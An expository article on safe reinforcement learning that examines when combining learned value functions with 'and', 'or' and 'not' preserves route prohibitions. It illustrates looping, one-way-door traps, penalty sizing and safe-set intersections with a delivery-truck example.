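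| Ending anywhere except the intended destination | η³ · R_step | −2,700 |

The extended value function takes the "intended destination" as an extra input, g. The penalty for passing through a named region applies only when the agent trains on a negated task for prioritised safety.

The multiplier η must be at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour the agent might need. Leahy and colleagues consider the shortest route between each pair of labelled places that crosses as few regions of a given kind as possible, and require η to be no smaller than the longest of these. If the longest is 30 steps and η is 30, a pure path loses at most 3 in step penalties. A path through an unwanted region loses 3 for the region alone, plus its own step penalties, so the pure path always has the higher total.

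The same reasoning sets the next level. In the worst case, a minimum-violation path enters another unwanted region on each of its 30 steps, for a total penalty of 90. If the agent stops at a wrong destination after one step, it receives a penalty of 90 plus the step penalty and loses the reward for reaching the goal. It therefore continues to the goal however many ordinary regions it has to cross. Under prioritised safety, entering the named region once carries the same penalty as entering other regions 30 times, so the agent prefers even the worst permitted route.

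Leahy and colleagues proved two theorems about single tasks on this basis. With the penalties for an ordinary task, the optimal policy takes a pure path if one exists and a minimum-violation path otherwise. With the additional penalty for a negated task, it takes a pure path or a prioritised-safety path. Both theorems require deterministic transitions, a policy that is optimal for the rewards, and a suitable η. A learning agent can't calculate η in advance because the route lengths are unknown. Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating it from experience or setting it very high, though the latter slows down training. They found that a smaller η than the proofs require is often enough in practice.

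### Computing "not" or training it

For minimum-violation paths, the agent can compute the negation from value functions it has already learned. The penalties for passing through regions depend on the intended destination but are the same in every task. The extended value function therefore still consists of a route penalty common to all tasks and a reward for stopping, as in the original algebra. Negation cancels the extra route penalty and swaps the two stopping rewards. The only change is in the empty task, which must now give the penalty for a wrong destination (−90 in the example) instead of the step penalty that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used.

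But this "not" still applies only to destinations. No plant is in a residential zone, so "plant and not residential" describes the same set of destinations as "plant", and the two have identical value functions. Adding the prohibition therefore doesn't change the truck's route. The truck avoids residential zones as much as it avoids every other labelled zone, on every trip, even with no hazardous waste on board. As a result, it may make a detour of up to 30 steps around a zone it is free to enter.

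This negation preserves the minimum-violation guarantee but does not ensure that the truck never enters the prohibited region. In Leahy and colleagues' grid world, one task is to reach C and not A. Where no pure path exists, the minimum-violation policy goes through A, while the prioritised-safety policy takes a much longer route around it.

For prioritised safety, the agent must train on "not A" as a separate task. The negation formula can't produce the heavier penalty because none of the functions it combines includes that penalty. For a trip to the plant through one residential zone, the universal task, the empty task and task R each include a penalty of 3 for the zone. Negation gives −3 + (−3) − (−3) = −3, but prioritised safety requires −90. Leahy and colleagues therefore train one additional function for each region that a later task may prohibit.

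Under prioritised safety, the agent also can't negate a combination of tasks directly. It first has to rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only in front of single tasks, for example by replacing "not (A or B)" with "not A and not B". This rewriting is always logically possible, but combining two trained negations can fail if they favour different routes.

With the additional function, the truck avoids driving through residential zones wherever a route without them exists. If every road to the plant crosses one, no prioritised-safety path exists and the theorem does not apply. The result then depends on the two penalties of 90 in the table. Suppose the truck combines "plant" with the trained "not residential". Ignoring the small negative reward for each step, delivering through one residential zone is worth 2 − 90 = −88, while stopping in a commercial zone is worth −90. The truck therefore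 breaks the prohibition and delivers. If every road crosses two residential zones, delivery is worth −178, and the truck stops in the commercial zone. The earlier version of the paper warns that an agent with prioritised safety may give up the goal to stay safe, but with these penalties the truck does so only when it would have to cross the prohibited regions more than once.

### What the experiments measured

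Leahy and colleagues tried the method in three environments. In the grid world, they computed the policies by value iteration, which solves the value equation directly and leaves no learning error. The resulting paths match the theory, including those for several combinations of tasks.

The second environment is also a grid, but the agent sees it as an image and collects coloured shapes. Leahy and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values, starting with reaching items without penalties. They allowed 2 million steps for this stage, although about 1 million were enough. They then added the penalties and trained for up to another 2 million steps. Finally, they trained for 20,000 to 60,000 steps on layouts where the items were close together, since random layouts tended to spread them out. Example pictures show a pure path to a square, a minimum-violation path for "blue and not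 circle" and a prioritised-safety path for "square and not purple".

The third environment is a physics simulation in which the agent chooses a force in two dimensions and receives 96 sensor readings like a laser scanner's. The agent can't compare every action when the range of actions is continuous, and Leahy and colleagues found no way to compute the negation directly, so they trained the negated tasks separately, even for minimum-violation paths. After up to 4 million steps in random scenes, they trained the policies for another million steps in the scene they used for the demonstration. The pictures show the agent going to the nearest sphere, for example, or to the nearest sphere that isn't purple.

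The results from the image grid and the simulation are examples of successful behaviour, and they show that neural networks can learn these paths. Leahy and colleagues chose the best policies from four training runs and did not report how often the agent entered a prohibited region or failed to reach its goal, so violation rates cannot be compared before and after combination.

Leahy and colleagues compared only training time, which they partly estimated. They counted a policy as trained once its average reward settled within 3% of the highest value reached, then multiplied the time for one task by the number of policies each method needs. Training the negated tasks added negligible time at this scale. Learning every combination separately took far longer, mainly because the number of combinations grows quickly. They also report that the penalties made training harder, because an agent that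 is still exploring receives very low rewards.

### How large the penalty has to be

Other researchers have also studied how large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of unsafe states. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks where entering an unsafe state ends the episode, so stopping there and entering it are the same. They define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. Their "Minmax penalty" is the larger of the worst ordinary penalty and

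(R_max − R_min) · D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference between their probabilities of ending safely from the same state, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

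In a deterministic environment where the agent can reach a safe goal, C is 1. With rewards between −0.1 and 2 and D = 10, the required penalty is 21. If the roads are so icy that a different policy changes the probability of a safe ending by only 1 percentage point, C is 0.01 and the penalty rises to 2,100. The penalty must be this large so that even a small reduction in risk outweighs everything the agent could gain by accepting the risk.

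Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that any penalty above this level gives a safe policy. They also state that any smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy, which is too strong. Suppose an agent can move in one step to either a safe goal with a reward of 100 or an unsafe state with a reward of 0. The formula gives a penalty of 100, but the agent chooses the safe goal even with no penalty.

Calculating C and D requires information about every policy, so the paper also proposes an estimate. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has predicted for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In a grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, the researchers found that larger fixed penalties, within a range of 0 to 5, lengthened training. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026)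 uses the same difference and reports that agents learn safe policies in complex continuous control tasks, with no extra settings to tune. Since the estimate comes from one task's values, a combination that requires longer detours may need a larger penalty.

With discounting, the time before failure also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that can never leave an unsafe state and receives a penalty at every step there. An unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and until then the agent can earn at most r_max per step. A safe action allows it to earn at least r_min per step forever. The safe action is therefore always better if the penalty per step exceeds (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 1.9 if failure comes within 10 steps,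 but about 193 if it can take 50.

A higher penalty is not always enough. For example, entropy regularisation rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, and Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then gives exactly the same policy as a strict prohibition. Above a certain penalty, however, the most likely action in each state is the same as under the prohibition.

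A penalty may also fail to keep the agent at a distance from a prohibited region. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting pillars, with part of the relevant information hidden. Adding a reward term based on the pillars' position produced a safety margin that raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs for each, did not. The experiment tested only those two increases, so a larger penalty might have worked. But a route that narrowly misses a pillar incurs no collision penalty, however large the penalty is, and may no longer be safe if the next pillar is wider.

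## Conjunction, when two prohibitions favour different routes

Suppose a truck has learned to reach the plant without entering zone C, and separately to reach it without entering zone D, and must now avoid both. In the Boolean task algebra, taking the lower of the two values for each destination is exact because the route cost is the same in every task. But if one task has a penalty for entering C and the other has a penalty for entering D, the route cost differs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that rewards differ only at the destinations, and Leahy and colleagues state that they relax it.

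Let K₁ and K₂ be the total rewards along the best route in each task, both negative, and R the reward for stopping at the plant. The minimum of the two values is then R + min(K₁, K₂), which uses the route with the lower total reward, though the two routes may be entirely different until they reach the plant. The relevant quantity for the truck is instead the total reward along the best single route that avoids both zones. Making the destination an input doesn't help, because both routes end at the plant.

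Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's finding that two value functions are enough depends on the same assumption. Neither the universal task nor the empty task includes the penalty for C, so neither contains the values for reaching the plant while avoiding C. If each of n zones can be forbidden or not, a single destination can have up to 2^n different best routes.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues write that all their assumptions can be broken in practice with minimal impact. But the reward they added for being near a destination was at most 0.1 per step, only enough to cancel the penalty for taking that step, while a penalty that enforces a route prohibition has to outweigh all the extra steps of a detour.

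### Why the minimum is never too low

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the true value of "and" is at most the lower of the separate values, whatever the rewards and whether or not transitions are random. The best policy for the combined task earns the lower of r₁ and r₂ at every step, so its total can't exceed what the same policy would earn in task 1, and that can't exceed the value of the best policy for task 1. The same is true of task 2.

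The proof in the paper computes the values in rounds, as for negation, and shows where the overstatement comes from. Let J be the value of the combined task and Q₁ and Q₂ the separate values, all after k rounds, and suppose J is at most min(Q₁, Q₂). The value of the combined task after the next round is then:

- min(r₁, r₂) + γ · E[max over a′ of J(s′, a′)]
- which is at most min(r₁, r₂) + γ · E[max over a′ of min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))]
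- which is at most min(r₁, r₂) + γ · E[min(max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′), max over a′ of Q₂(s′, a′))]
- which is at most min(r₁, r₂) + γ · min(E[max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′)], E[max over a′ of Q₂(s′, a′)])
- which is at most min(r₁ + γ · E[max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′)], r₂ + γ · E[max over a′ of Q₂(s′, a′)])

The last line is the minimum of the separate values after the next round, so the bound holds in every round. (The paper's appendix prints two of the properties it uses the wrong way round, but the bound is correct.)

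The third line allows a different next action for each task, although the truck can take only one. This is the main source of error when two prohibitions favour different routes. The fourth line adds an error only if transitions are random, and the last line adds an error when the penalties fall at different times. For example, suppose a two-step road crosses C and then D, with a penalty of 1 per step and a further 100 for each forbidden entry. The road has a value of −102 in each separate task, but −202 in the combined task.

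If the tasks differ only at their destinations, none of these errors arises for a given destination, because transitions are deterministic and both tasks have the same best next action and the same rewards along the way. When the prohibitions apply to routes, the minimum of the two values can be too high, because each value assumes a continuation that the other prohibition may forbid.

### A truck that turns back forever

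From a junction, s, the truck can take three roads to the plant. One takes two steps and crosses C, another takes two steps and crosses D, and a third takes six steps and crosses neither. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and entering a forbidden zone adds a penalty of 100. The first square on the long road is u, and the truck can turn round on this road. The table omits the reward at the plant because it is the same in every task.

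| Position and action | Avoid C | Avoid D | Minimum | True value for avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At s, take the road through C | −102 | −2 | −102 | −102 |
| At s, take the road through D | −2 | −102 | −102 | −102 |
| At s, take the long road | −4 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| At u, turn back | −3 | −3 | −3 | −7 |
| At u, go on | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A truck that only has to avoid C would take the road through D. If it starts along the long road instead, it does best to turn back to s and take the road through D, for a total of four steps. A truck that only has to avoid D would also turn back, but would then take the road through C. The long road therefore has a value of −4 in both tasks.

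At s, the long road correctly has the higher minimum, −4 against −102. At u, turning back is worth −3 and going on is worth −5, so the truck returns to s. There it chooses the long road again, so it moves back and forth between the two squares forever. The combined policy obeys both route prohibitions, since the truck never enters C or D, but it loses the separate guarantee of reaching the plant.

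The same action is best at u for both tasks, but for incompatible reasons that the values do not record. Leahy and colleagues call this behaviour chattering and explain that an extended value function stores only the best path to each destination. The value of any other action usually reflects stepping off that path and back onto it, which adds two steps. The long road is therefore worth −4 at s, two less than the best road.

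No penalty makes the truck drive the long road to the plant. With a penalty below 2, it drives through one of the zones, and above 2 it loops. Even a penalty of 1,000 only lowers the value of the two short roads at s to −1,002 and leaves all the other minimum values the same. If the short roads take k steps and the long one L, turning back at u is worth −(k + 1) and going on is worth −(L − 1), so the truck loops whenever the long road is more than two steps longer than the short ones. If the truck could also wait at s for a reward of −1, waiting would be worth −3 and it would not set off.

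The composed values are also inconsistent with one another. Turning back has a composed value of −3, but it gives a reward of −1 and leads to s, where the best value is −4, so its value should be −5. Adamczyk and colleagues use such discrepancies to obtain a lower bound on the true value. They define an additional task whose reward at each step is the size of the discrepancy, and subtract its value from the minimum. Here the discrepancy is 2 whenever the truck arrives back at s and 0 otherwise, so the best policy for the additional task is the loop. The proof requires discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lower bound for the long road is −100, the value of driving back and forth forever, whereas its true value is about −5.9.

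Learning the additional task takes further training. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) avoids this by computing bounds from only the largest and smallest discrepancies. For the long road, the lower bound is about −195. Both bounds are correct, but a designer could not tell from either one whether the truck will arrive.

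### What Leahy and colleagues proved

Leahy and colleagues proved that the minimum and maximum preserve the two kinds of path they define, minimum-violation and prioritised-safety, when transitions are deterministic and each learned value function is optimal. For "and", the proof also requires that at least one destination satisfy both tasks.

For minimum-violation paths, the proof for "and" is close to the original one, because the penalties on the way to a given destination are the same in every task. So if the destination satisfies both tasks, both value functions give it the same value and the same best action. If it fails one of them, that task's value includes the heavy penalty for stopping there, and taking the minimum keeps that low value.

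For prioritised safety, the theorem also requires that the agent either uses only one separately trained negated task at a time or has a value function that stores additional paths through certain other regions. The single negated task may cover several regions, such as "not C and not D", but the agent must have learned it as one task.

Conjunction works with one negated task because that task's rewards on the way are never higher than those of an ordinary task. For a destination that satisfies both, the combined rewards and values are therefore those of the negated task, and taking the minimum gives these values. With two negated tasks, "not C" has the lower reward in C and "not D" has the lower reward in D, so neither value function is correct everywhere. Leahy and colleagues add that looping remains possible even under their condition if every path enters a prohibited region.

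"Or" is easier because the higher of two values always belongs to a route that the truck can drive, the one taken by one of the learned policies. After each step the truck can continue on that route or switch to a better one, so the value of its position rises by at least the size of the step penalty and it can't go round in circles. The general bound of Adamczyk and colleagues is also reversed for "or", where the true value is at least the higher of the separate values.

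However, "not C or not D" is a weak prohibition. In their earlier version, Leahy and colleagues explain that an agent following "or" avoids only the intersection of the regions that the two tasks avoid. It may therefore enter C and D at different times. Suppose the costs are still 1 and 100, and a truck can either cross D in two steps or drive round it and reach the plant in twenty. After crossing D, it can reach the plant in two more steps through C or six round it. At the start, "avoid C" has the higher value (−8 against −20), so the truck crosses D. After that, "avoid D" has the higher value (−2 against −6), so the truck crosses C. Either policy alone would have kept the truck out of one zone, but the combination enters both because the values don't record where the truck has been.

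Continuous actions, such as a steering force, make "and" even harder because the agent can't compare every possible action. Leahy and colleagues therefore let it choose between the two actions that the learned policies recommend. They restrict this method to minimum-violation paths, since under prioritised safety the right action may not be the best one for either task. At the junction, one policy recommends the road through D and the other the road through C, so either choice would immediately break a prohibition.

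### Two grids that differ in one square

To show the problem, Leahy and colleagues built two small grids and gave the agent the task "A and B and not C and not D" in each. The grids are identical except that the first has one square labelled E and the second has two. Every starting position in the first grid has a pure path, which enters no labelled region before the destination, but some positions in the second have none. They again used value iteration, so learning errors did not affect the results.

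They expected every method to give the same policy in the grid with pure paths, apart from ties between equally short ones. In the other grid, the methods differed:

| Method | Result where no pure path exists |
|---|---|
| Minimum-violation | Goes through D, although the task prohibits it |
| Prioritised safety, with "not C" and "not D" trained separately | Moves back and forth between two squares |
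| Prioritised safety, with "not C and not D" trained as one task | Goes through E to the destination |

The truck's town shows why one additional square can matter so much. Leahy and colleagues penalise entering every labelled zone, not only the one the prohibition names. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step, 30 more for entering any labelled zone, and 900 more for entering the named zone. The long road crosses no labelled zone, so its value is −6 in both tasks, compared with −32 for the better short road. Both policies therefore take the long road, and so does their combination. The loop in the earlier example arose because "avoid C" had no penalty for entering D.

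Suppose that a third labelled zone, E, lies halfway along the long road. The long road is then worth −36, so the best route under "avoid C" is the road through D, at −32, and the best route under "avoid D" is the road through C. At s, the minimum is −34 for the long road and −902 for each short one. At u, turning back is worth −33 and continuing is worth −35, so the truck loops again.

More generally, two negated tasks can't produce a loop from a position with a pure path to a suitable destination, provided the penalties are large enough. In both tasks, the agent loses reward only for the steps on that path, and the path has a higher return than any route through a labelled region. The best action therefore has the same value in both tasks, and no other action has a higher value in either. The minimum still selects an action on a shortest pure path, so each step brings the agent closer to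 the destination.

This supports the finding of Leahy and colleagues that simple composition often works in practice. In their main grid world, they combined separately trained negated tasks, including "not A and not B" and "A and not B and not C", without meeting the additional condition, and saw no looping. Their results do not show how common loops are, because they chose the grid that does loop specifically to cause the problem, and they did not test a sample of layouts or report how many starting positions led to a loop.

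The risk depends on how much of the map is divided into zones. In a warehouse with a few marked areas and plenty of open floor, most trips have a pure path and the minimum works. In a town where every street belongs to a residential or commercial zone, few trips have a pure path, and two separately trained prohibitions can easily favour different routes.

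## Prohibitions that can be kept singly but not together

A truck can stay out of forbidden zones by moving back and forth between two squares, although it then never delivers its load. This only works where the truck can turn round. Elsewhere, combining two route prohibitions may lead it to a place where it has to break one of them, even though it could have kept either one alone.

### Safe sets and the worst moment on a route

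The safe set of a route prohibition is the set of states from which some policy can keep the prohibition forever. It is usually smaller than the set of states that are not forbidden. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the safe set for a model car that has to stay on a race track. As the car's speed rises, the region of safe positions shrinks inwards from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs more room to brake or turn.

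An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so it mixes the prohibition with the length of the route. A safety value function records only the worst moment. Let the margin l(s) be negative if state s is forbidden and zero or higher if it is not. The safety value function is then

V(s) = max over policies of min over t of l(s_t),

where s_t is the state after t steps. If V(s) is zero or higher, some policy keeps the prohibition forever, so s belongs to the safe set. If V(s) is negative, every policy breaks the prohibition sooner or later. With deterministic transitions, the function satisfies an equation much like the one for ordinary values, but with a minimum in place of the sum:

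V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) ).

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learn the same function with the sign reversed. They prefer it to a limit on average cost because a car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, and the average over a journey can stay within the limit even if the car collides once. But the safety value function doesn't include the goal, so nothing would direct a truck to the plant if it always took the action with the highest safety value.

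If an agent is prohibited from entering zone C and from entering zone D, the joint safe set contains the states from which a single policy can avoid both zones forever. Such a policy also keeps each prohibition separately, so the joint safe set lies inside the intersection of the two separate safe sets. The intersection can be larger, because it requires only that some policy avoids C forever and some policy, possibly a different one, avoids D forever.

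### A one-way door

Suppose two roads lead from a truck's starting square to the plant. The first goes through a one-way door and reaches a fork after one step. From the fork, one branch crosses zone C, the other crosses zone D, and each reaches the plant in two steps. The second road is an eight-step detour that crosses neither zone. The truck can't turn back on either road, and the traffic behind it keeps it from stopping. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and entering a forbidden zone adds 100. The table again omits the reward at the plant.

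| Position and action | Avoid C | Avoid D | Minimum | True value for avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, go through the door | −3 | −3 | −3 | −103 |
| At the start, take the detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| At the fork, take the branch through C | −102 | −2 | −102 | −102 |
| At the fork, take the branch through D | −2 | −102 | −102 | −102 |

A truck that only has to avoid C would go through the door and then cross D. A truck that only has to avoid D would go through the door and then cross C. Going through the door is therefore worth −3 in both tasks, while the detour is worth −8, so the combined policy goes through the door. At the fork, the truck has to enter one of the two zones. By then it has given up the detour, which would have avoided both zones but taken five more steps.

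A larger penalty doesn't help. Even if the penalty for entering a zone were a million, the door would still be worth −3 in both tasks, because neither separate policy ever incurs that penalty.

When the truck begins at the starting square, each separate policy keeps its own prohibition, and a joint policy that took the detour would keep both. The method of combination is therefore responsible for the violation. If the truck starts at the fork instead, each separate policy still keeps its own prohibition, but no policy can keep both, so no method of combination could preserve the guarantee.

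Taking the minimum of two safety value functions leads to the same mistake. Suppose the margin is 1 outside a zone and −1 inside it. At the fork, the safety value is 1 for C and 1 for D, so the minimum is 1, but the true joint value is −1. At the start, the door and the detour both have a minimum of 1, so the minimum does not rank the detour above the door.

As with looping, the penalties used by Leahy and colleagues keep the truck from going through the door only if the detour crosses no labelled zone. With a penalty of 30 for any labelled zone, the door has a value of −33 in both tasks and the detour has a value of −8. If there is a third labelled zone on the detour, the detour's value falls to −38 and the truck goes through the door again.

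The result also depends on whether the truck can stop. If it could wait at the fork, waiting would be worth −3 in both tasks, more than the −102 for either branch. The truck would then wait there forever, keeping both prohibitions but never delivering.

### Actions that suit both prohibitions

A designer can find such traps by checking one step at a time. Let I be the intersection of the two separate safe sets. If every state in I has at least one action that leads to a state in I, then I is the joint safe set.

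This is true because an agent that starts anywhere in I can take such an action, remain in I, and repeat this forever. No state in I is forbidden under either prohibition, so the agent keeps both, and every state in I belongs to the joint safe set. The joint safe set also lies inside I, so the two are equal. The converse also holds. If I is the joint safe set, then from each state in I some policy keeps both prohibitions. Its first action must lead to a state from which both can still be kept, and that state is in I.

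In the trap, I contains the start, the fork, the detour and the plant, where the episode ends and the truck is safe. The fork fails the test because one branch leaves the safe set for C and the other leaves the safe set for D. The designer can remove the fork from I and test the remaining states again, since removing a state may leave others without a suitable action. The truck can still take the detour from the start, so all the remaining states pass and form the joint safe set. In a finite environment this procedure always ends with the joint safe set, because each round removes only states from which no policy can keep both prohibitions.

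The test also determines when the minimum of ordinary value functions keeps the agent out of both zones. Suppose that from every state in either safe set, the truck can reach the plant within L steps while keeping that set's prohibition. An action that stays in both sets is then worth at least −(L + 1) in each task. An action that leaves one of them makes a violation unavoidable, so its value in that task is at most −(p + 1), where p is the penalty for entering the zone. If p is greater than L and every state in I has an action that stays in I, the greedy policy always picks one. It never enters either zone, although it may still loop.

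The designer can also use the composed values to find where the test fails. At the fork, each task has an action with a value of −2, but no action has a minimum above −102. Whenever every action has a minimum below −p but each task has an action with a value above −p, no action satisfies both prohibitions. This check requires no further training, but the designer has to apply it to every state in advance. If the truck checks only its current state, it finds the conflict after it has already gone through the door.

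Testing prohibitions in pairs does not show whether all of them can be kept together. If a fork has three branches, through C, D and E, prohibiting any two leaves one open, but prohibiting all three leaves none. Success with all three also does not imply success with each pair, because removing a prohibition can enlarge the intersection, and the added states may include a trap. If the agent has to follow any combination of n prohibitions, the designer has to test up to 2^n intersections.

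### Barrier functions with limited controls

Control engineers have studied the same problem for vehicles that move continuously. They often describe a safe set with a control barrier function, which is zero at the set's boundary. At every point in the set, some control must limit how fast the vehicle approaches the boundary, and at the boundary some control must keep it from crossing. With several barrier functions, one control must satisfy all these conditions at once.

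*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example in which no such control exists. A vehicle moving in a plane can accelerate by at most 1 forwards or backwards and at most 1 sideways. Two walls meet in a corner ahead of it. If they meet at a right angle, the difficult state is 0.25 from the corner, with the vehicle heading straight towards it at speed 1. The vehicle has to brake fully to avoid either wall, but it also has to steer fully right to avoid the left wall and fully left to avoid the right wall. It can satisfy either condition alone but not both together, and it hits a wall because full braking takes a distance of 0.5.

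The limit on acceleration causes the conflict. If the vehicle could brake at 2 instead of 1, it could stop exactly at the corner without steering and satisfy both conditions. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves that conflicts never arise for a broad class of constraints if the controls have no limits. In this class, each constraint keeps one quantity, such as a drone's height, between a lower and an upper bound. The controls must be able to change each quantity independently, so constraints on different quantities don't interfere. The two bounds on a single quantity are compatible because there is a gap between them. The result doesn't apply to a truck with a handful of actions, because its controls are very limited.

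Breeden and Panagou also proved a continuous version of the shared-action test. If the vehicle always uses a control that satisfies every barrier condition, it stays in the intersection of the sets. *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) similarly treats several safe sets under limited controls, but doesn't require the controls to change smoothly over time.

To ensure that a common control exists, Breeden and Panagou design each barrier function as if the vehicle had only part of its control range, leaving the rest for the other constraints. They also require, among other conditions, that no two barrier functions push the controls in opposing directions. In the example, this holds if the corner is no sharper than a right angle. Where the method is not enough, they remove the remaining problem states with an iterative algorithm, which needs to check only where the boundaries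 of several sets meet. The resulting safe region is generally smaller than the largest possible one.

Combining prohibitions with "or" causes no such difficulty. *SafeSpace* (2026) uses the fact that if an agent can stay forever in each of several sets, it can stay forever in their union by remaining in the set where it starts. For the same reason, an agent that must avoid only the overlap of C and D is safe if it can avoid either zone. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) makes this point for systems whose parts are analysed separately.

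### Leaking corners

Another branch of control theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes safety value functions directly from a model of how the system moves. Researchers in this field use the term "leaky corner" or "leaking corner" for the states in the intersection but outside the joint safe set.

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this problem with three simulated air taxis in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. The aircraft have to keep a minimum distance apart, but they turn slowly and can't fly slower than 60 knots, so they can't stop to resolve a conflict. The researchers computed the safe set for a pair of aircraft and used it to correct unsafe actions. This prevented a collision between two aircraft. They then placed three aircraft so that each pair was in its safe set. All three tried to avoid one another,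 but they still came closer than the minimum distance.

Computing the joint safe set would require a model of the relative motion of all three aircraft, and the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. The computation for a pair finished within an hour. Choi and colleagues say it is an open problem to find leaky corners without repeating the whole analysis for all the constraints together.

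They proved a more cautious condition instead. An aircraft has no conflicting constraints if at most one neighbour is close enough to force a violation by behaving in the worst possible way. The aircraft can then coordinate with that neighbour while the others keep away, whatever the aircraft does. In one setting, the minimum distance is 2,200 feet and conflicts become possible at 4,600 feet. The condition rules out many safe states. It also covers conflicts for only one aircraft, whose neighbours may still get in each other's way.

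### Supervisors that block each other

Wonham and Ramadge studied a related question in the 1980s for supervisors, programs that control a system only by disabling some of its possible events. When two supervisors work together, an event can occur only if neither disables it. At the fork, the supervisor for C would block one branch and the supervisor for D would block the other. A system that can stop would then do so without violating either prohibition, but it would not finish the delivery.

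Wonham and Ramadge call two specifications non-conflicting if every sequence of events that can be extended to a complete run under each specification separately can also be extended to a complete run that satisfies both. This condition rules out blocking, so in their theory a conflict between two prohibitions prevents the system from finishing its task but doesn't make it break either prohibition. In the trap, however, the truck has to choose a branch even when both are closed.

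### Combining constraints before learning

All these difficulties arise because the designer combines the results of separate calculations. Combining the constraints first and then learning one value function gives the exact joint safe set. For a fixed route, the order makes no difference, because the worst moment for the lower of two margins is also the lower of the two worst moments. It matters once the agent can choose its route. Let m_C(π) and m_D(π) be the worst margins on the route that policy π takes. Then

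max over π of min( m_C(π), m_D(π) ) ≤ min( max over π of m_C(π), max over π of m_D(π) ).

The left side requires one policy for both prohibitions, while the right side allows a different one for each. At the fork, the left side is −1 and the right side is 1.

Wang and colleagues combine the constraints on their model car into one margin before computing a single safety value function. The margin is the smallest of four numbers: the car's distance from the edge of the track, how far its speed is above the minimum, how far its speed is below the maximum, and how far its turning rate is below the limit. They compute the function on a grid of about 159 million points. The car's state has five variables, and the method becomes impractical with more than about six.

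Learning can replace the grid when there are more variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also takes the minimum of several safety requirements before learning a single safety value function. *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and a change of sign for "not", so it can express conditions such as "at least two of these three". It then trains a neural network to approximate one barrier function for the combined condition, with limits on the controls. The paper tests this method on a simple two-variable system and a seven-variable model of an F-16 fighter.

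Changing the sign is correct for a constraint, although it failed for the value of reaching a zone. A constraint describes only the present state, so it doesn't depend on what the agent will do next. Logical operations on constraints are therefore exact, and the agent learns during training how the constraints affect its later actions.

The same distinction appears in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026). Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. So and colleagues construct optimal policies for a large family of temporal logic formulas. Under their rules for building formulas, "or" can join any two members of the family, but "and" can join a member only to a condition on the present state. "Always avoid C, and always avoid D" does not fit the rule for "and", but it means the same as "always avoid both C and D", which the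 family includes. A designer can therefore rewrite the two prohibitions as one before calculating any values.

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues applies to ordinary value functions in the same way. If the designer treats C and D as one set of forbidden states and trains once with a large enough penalty, the door is worth −103 and the detour −8, so the truck takes the detour. But this trains the agent on the combined task, so each new combination of prohibitions requires new training, which composition was meant to avoid.

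### When every destination is forbidden

Prohibitions can also contradict each other, so that no policy could keep them all, whatever state it starts from. In the building with four destinations, for example, a user might ask the agent to stop in a top room and also not to stop in a top room, or might forbid all four rooms one by one. Every destination then has the low reward, and the composed values are those of the empty task: −0.3 for top-left, −0.6 for top-right, −0.5 for bottom-left and −0.8 for bottom-right.

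The highest composed value is −0.3, so the agent walks two steps to top-left and stops there. The composition is exact, and an agent trained directly on the contradictory task would do the same. Neither agent shows any sign of the conflict, because a greedy policy takes the highest-valued action even when every action is bad.

A low value alone is not enough to detect the contradiction, because a permitted room can have an even lower value if it is far away. Top-left is worth −0.3 in the contradictory task, where every room is forbidden. Bottom-right was worth −0.5 when a long wall put it 25 steps away, although the agent was allowed to stop there. A threshold that rejected the contradictory task would therefore also reject the long but permitted trip.

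Comparing the values with those of the empty task removes the effect of distance. For each destination g, the agent calculates

Q̄(s, g, a) − Q̄_empty(s, g, a),

using the best action towards g. The route costs cancel, leaving 2.1 for a wanted destination and 0 for an unwanted one. For "not top and not left", the difference at bottom-right is 1.3 − (−0.8) = 2.1, and elsewhere it is 0. For "top and not top", it is 0 everywhere. If the agent can't reach a destination, its value is the same in every task, so the difference is again 0. A largest difference of 0 therefore means that the agent can't reach any permitted destination from its present state.

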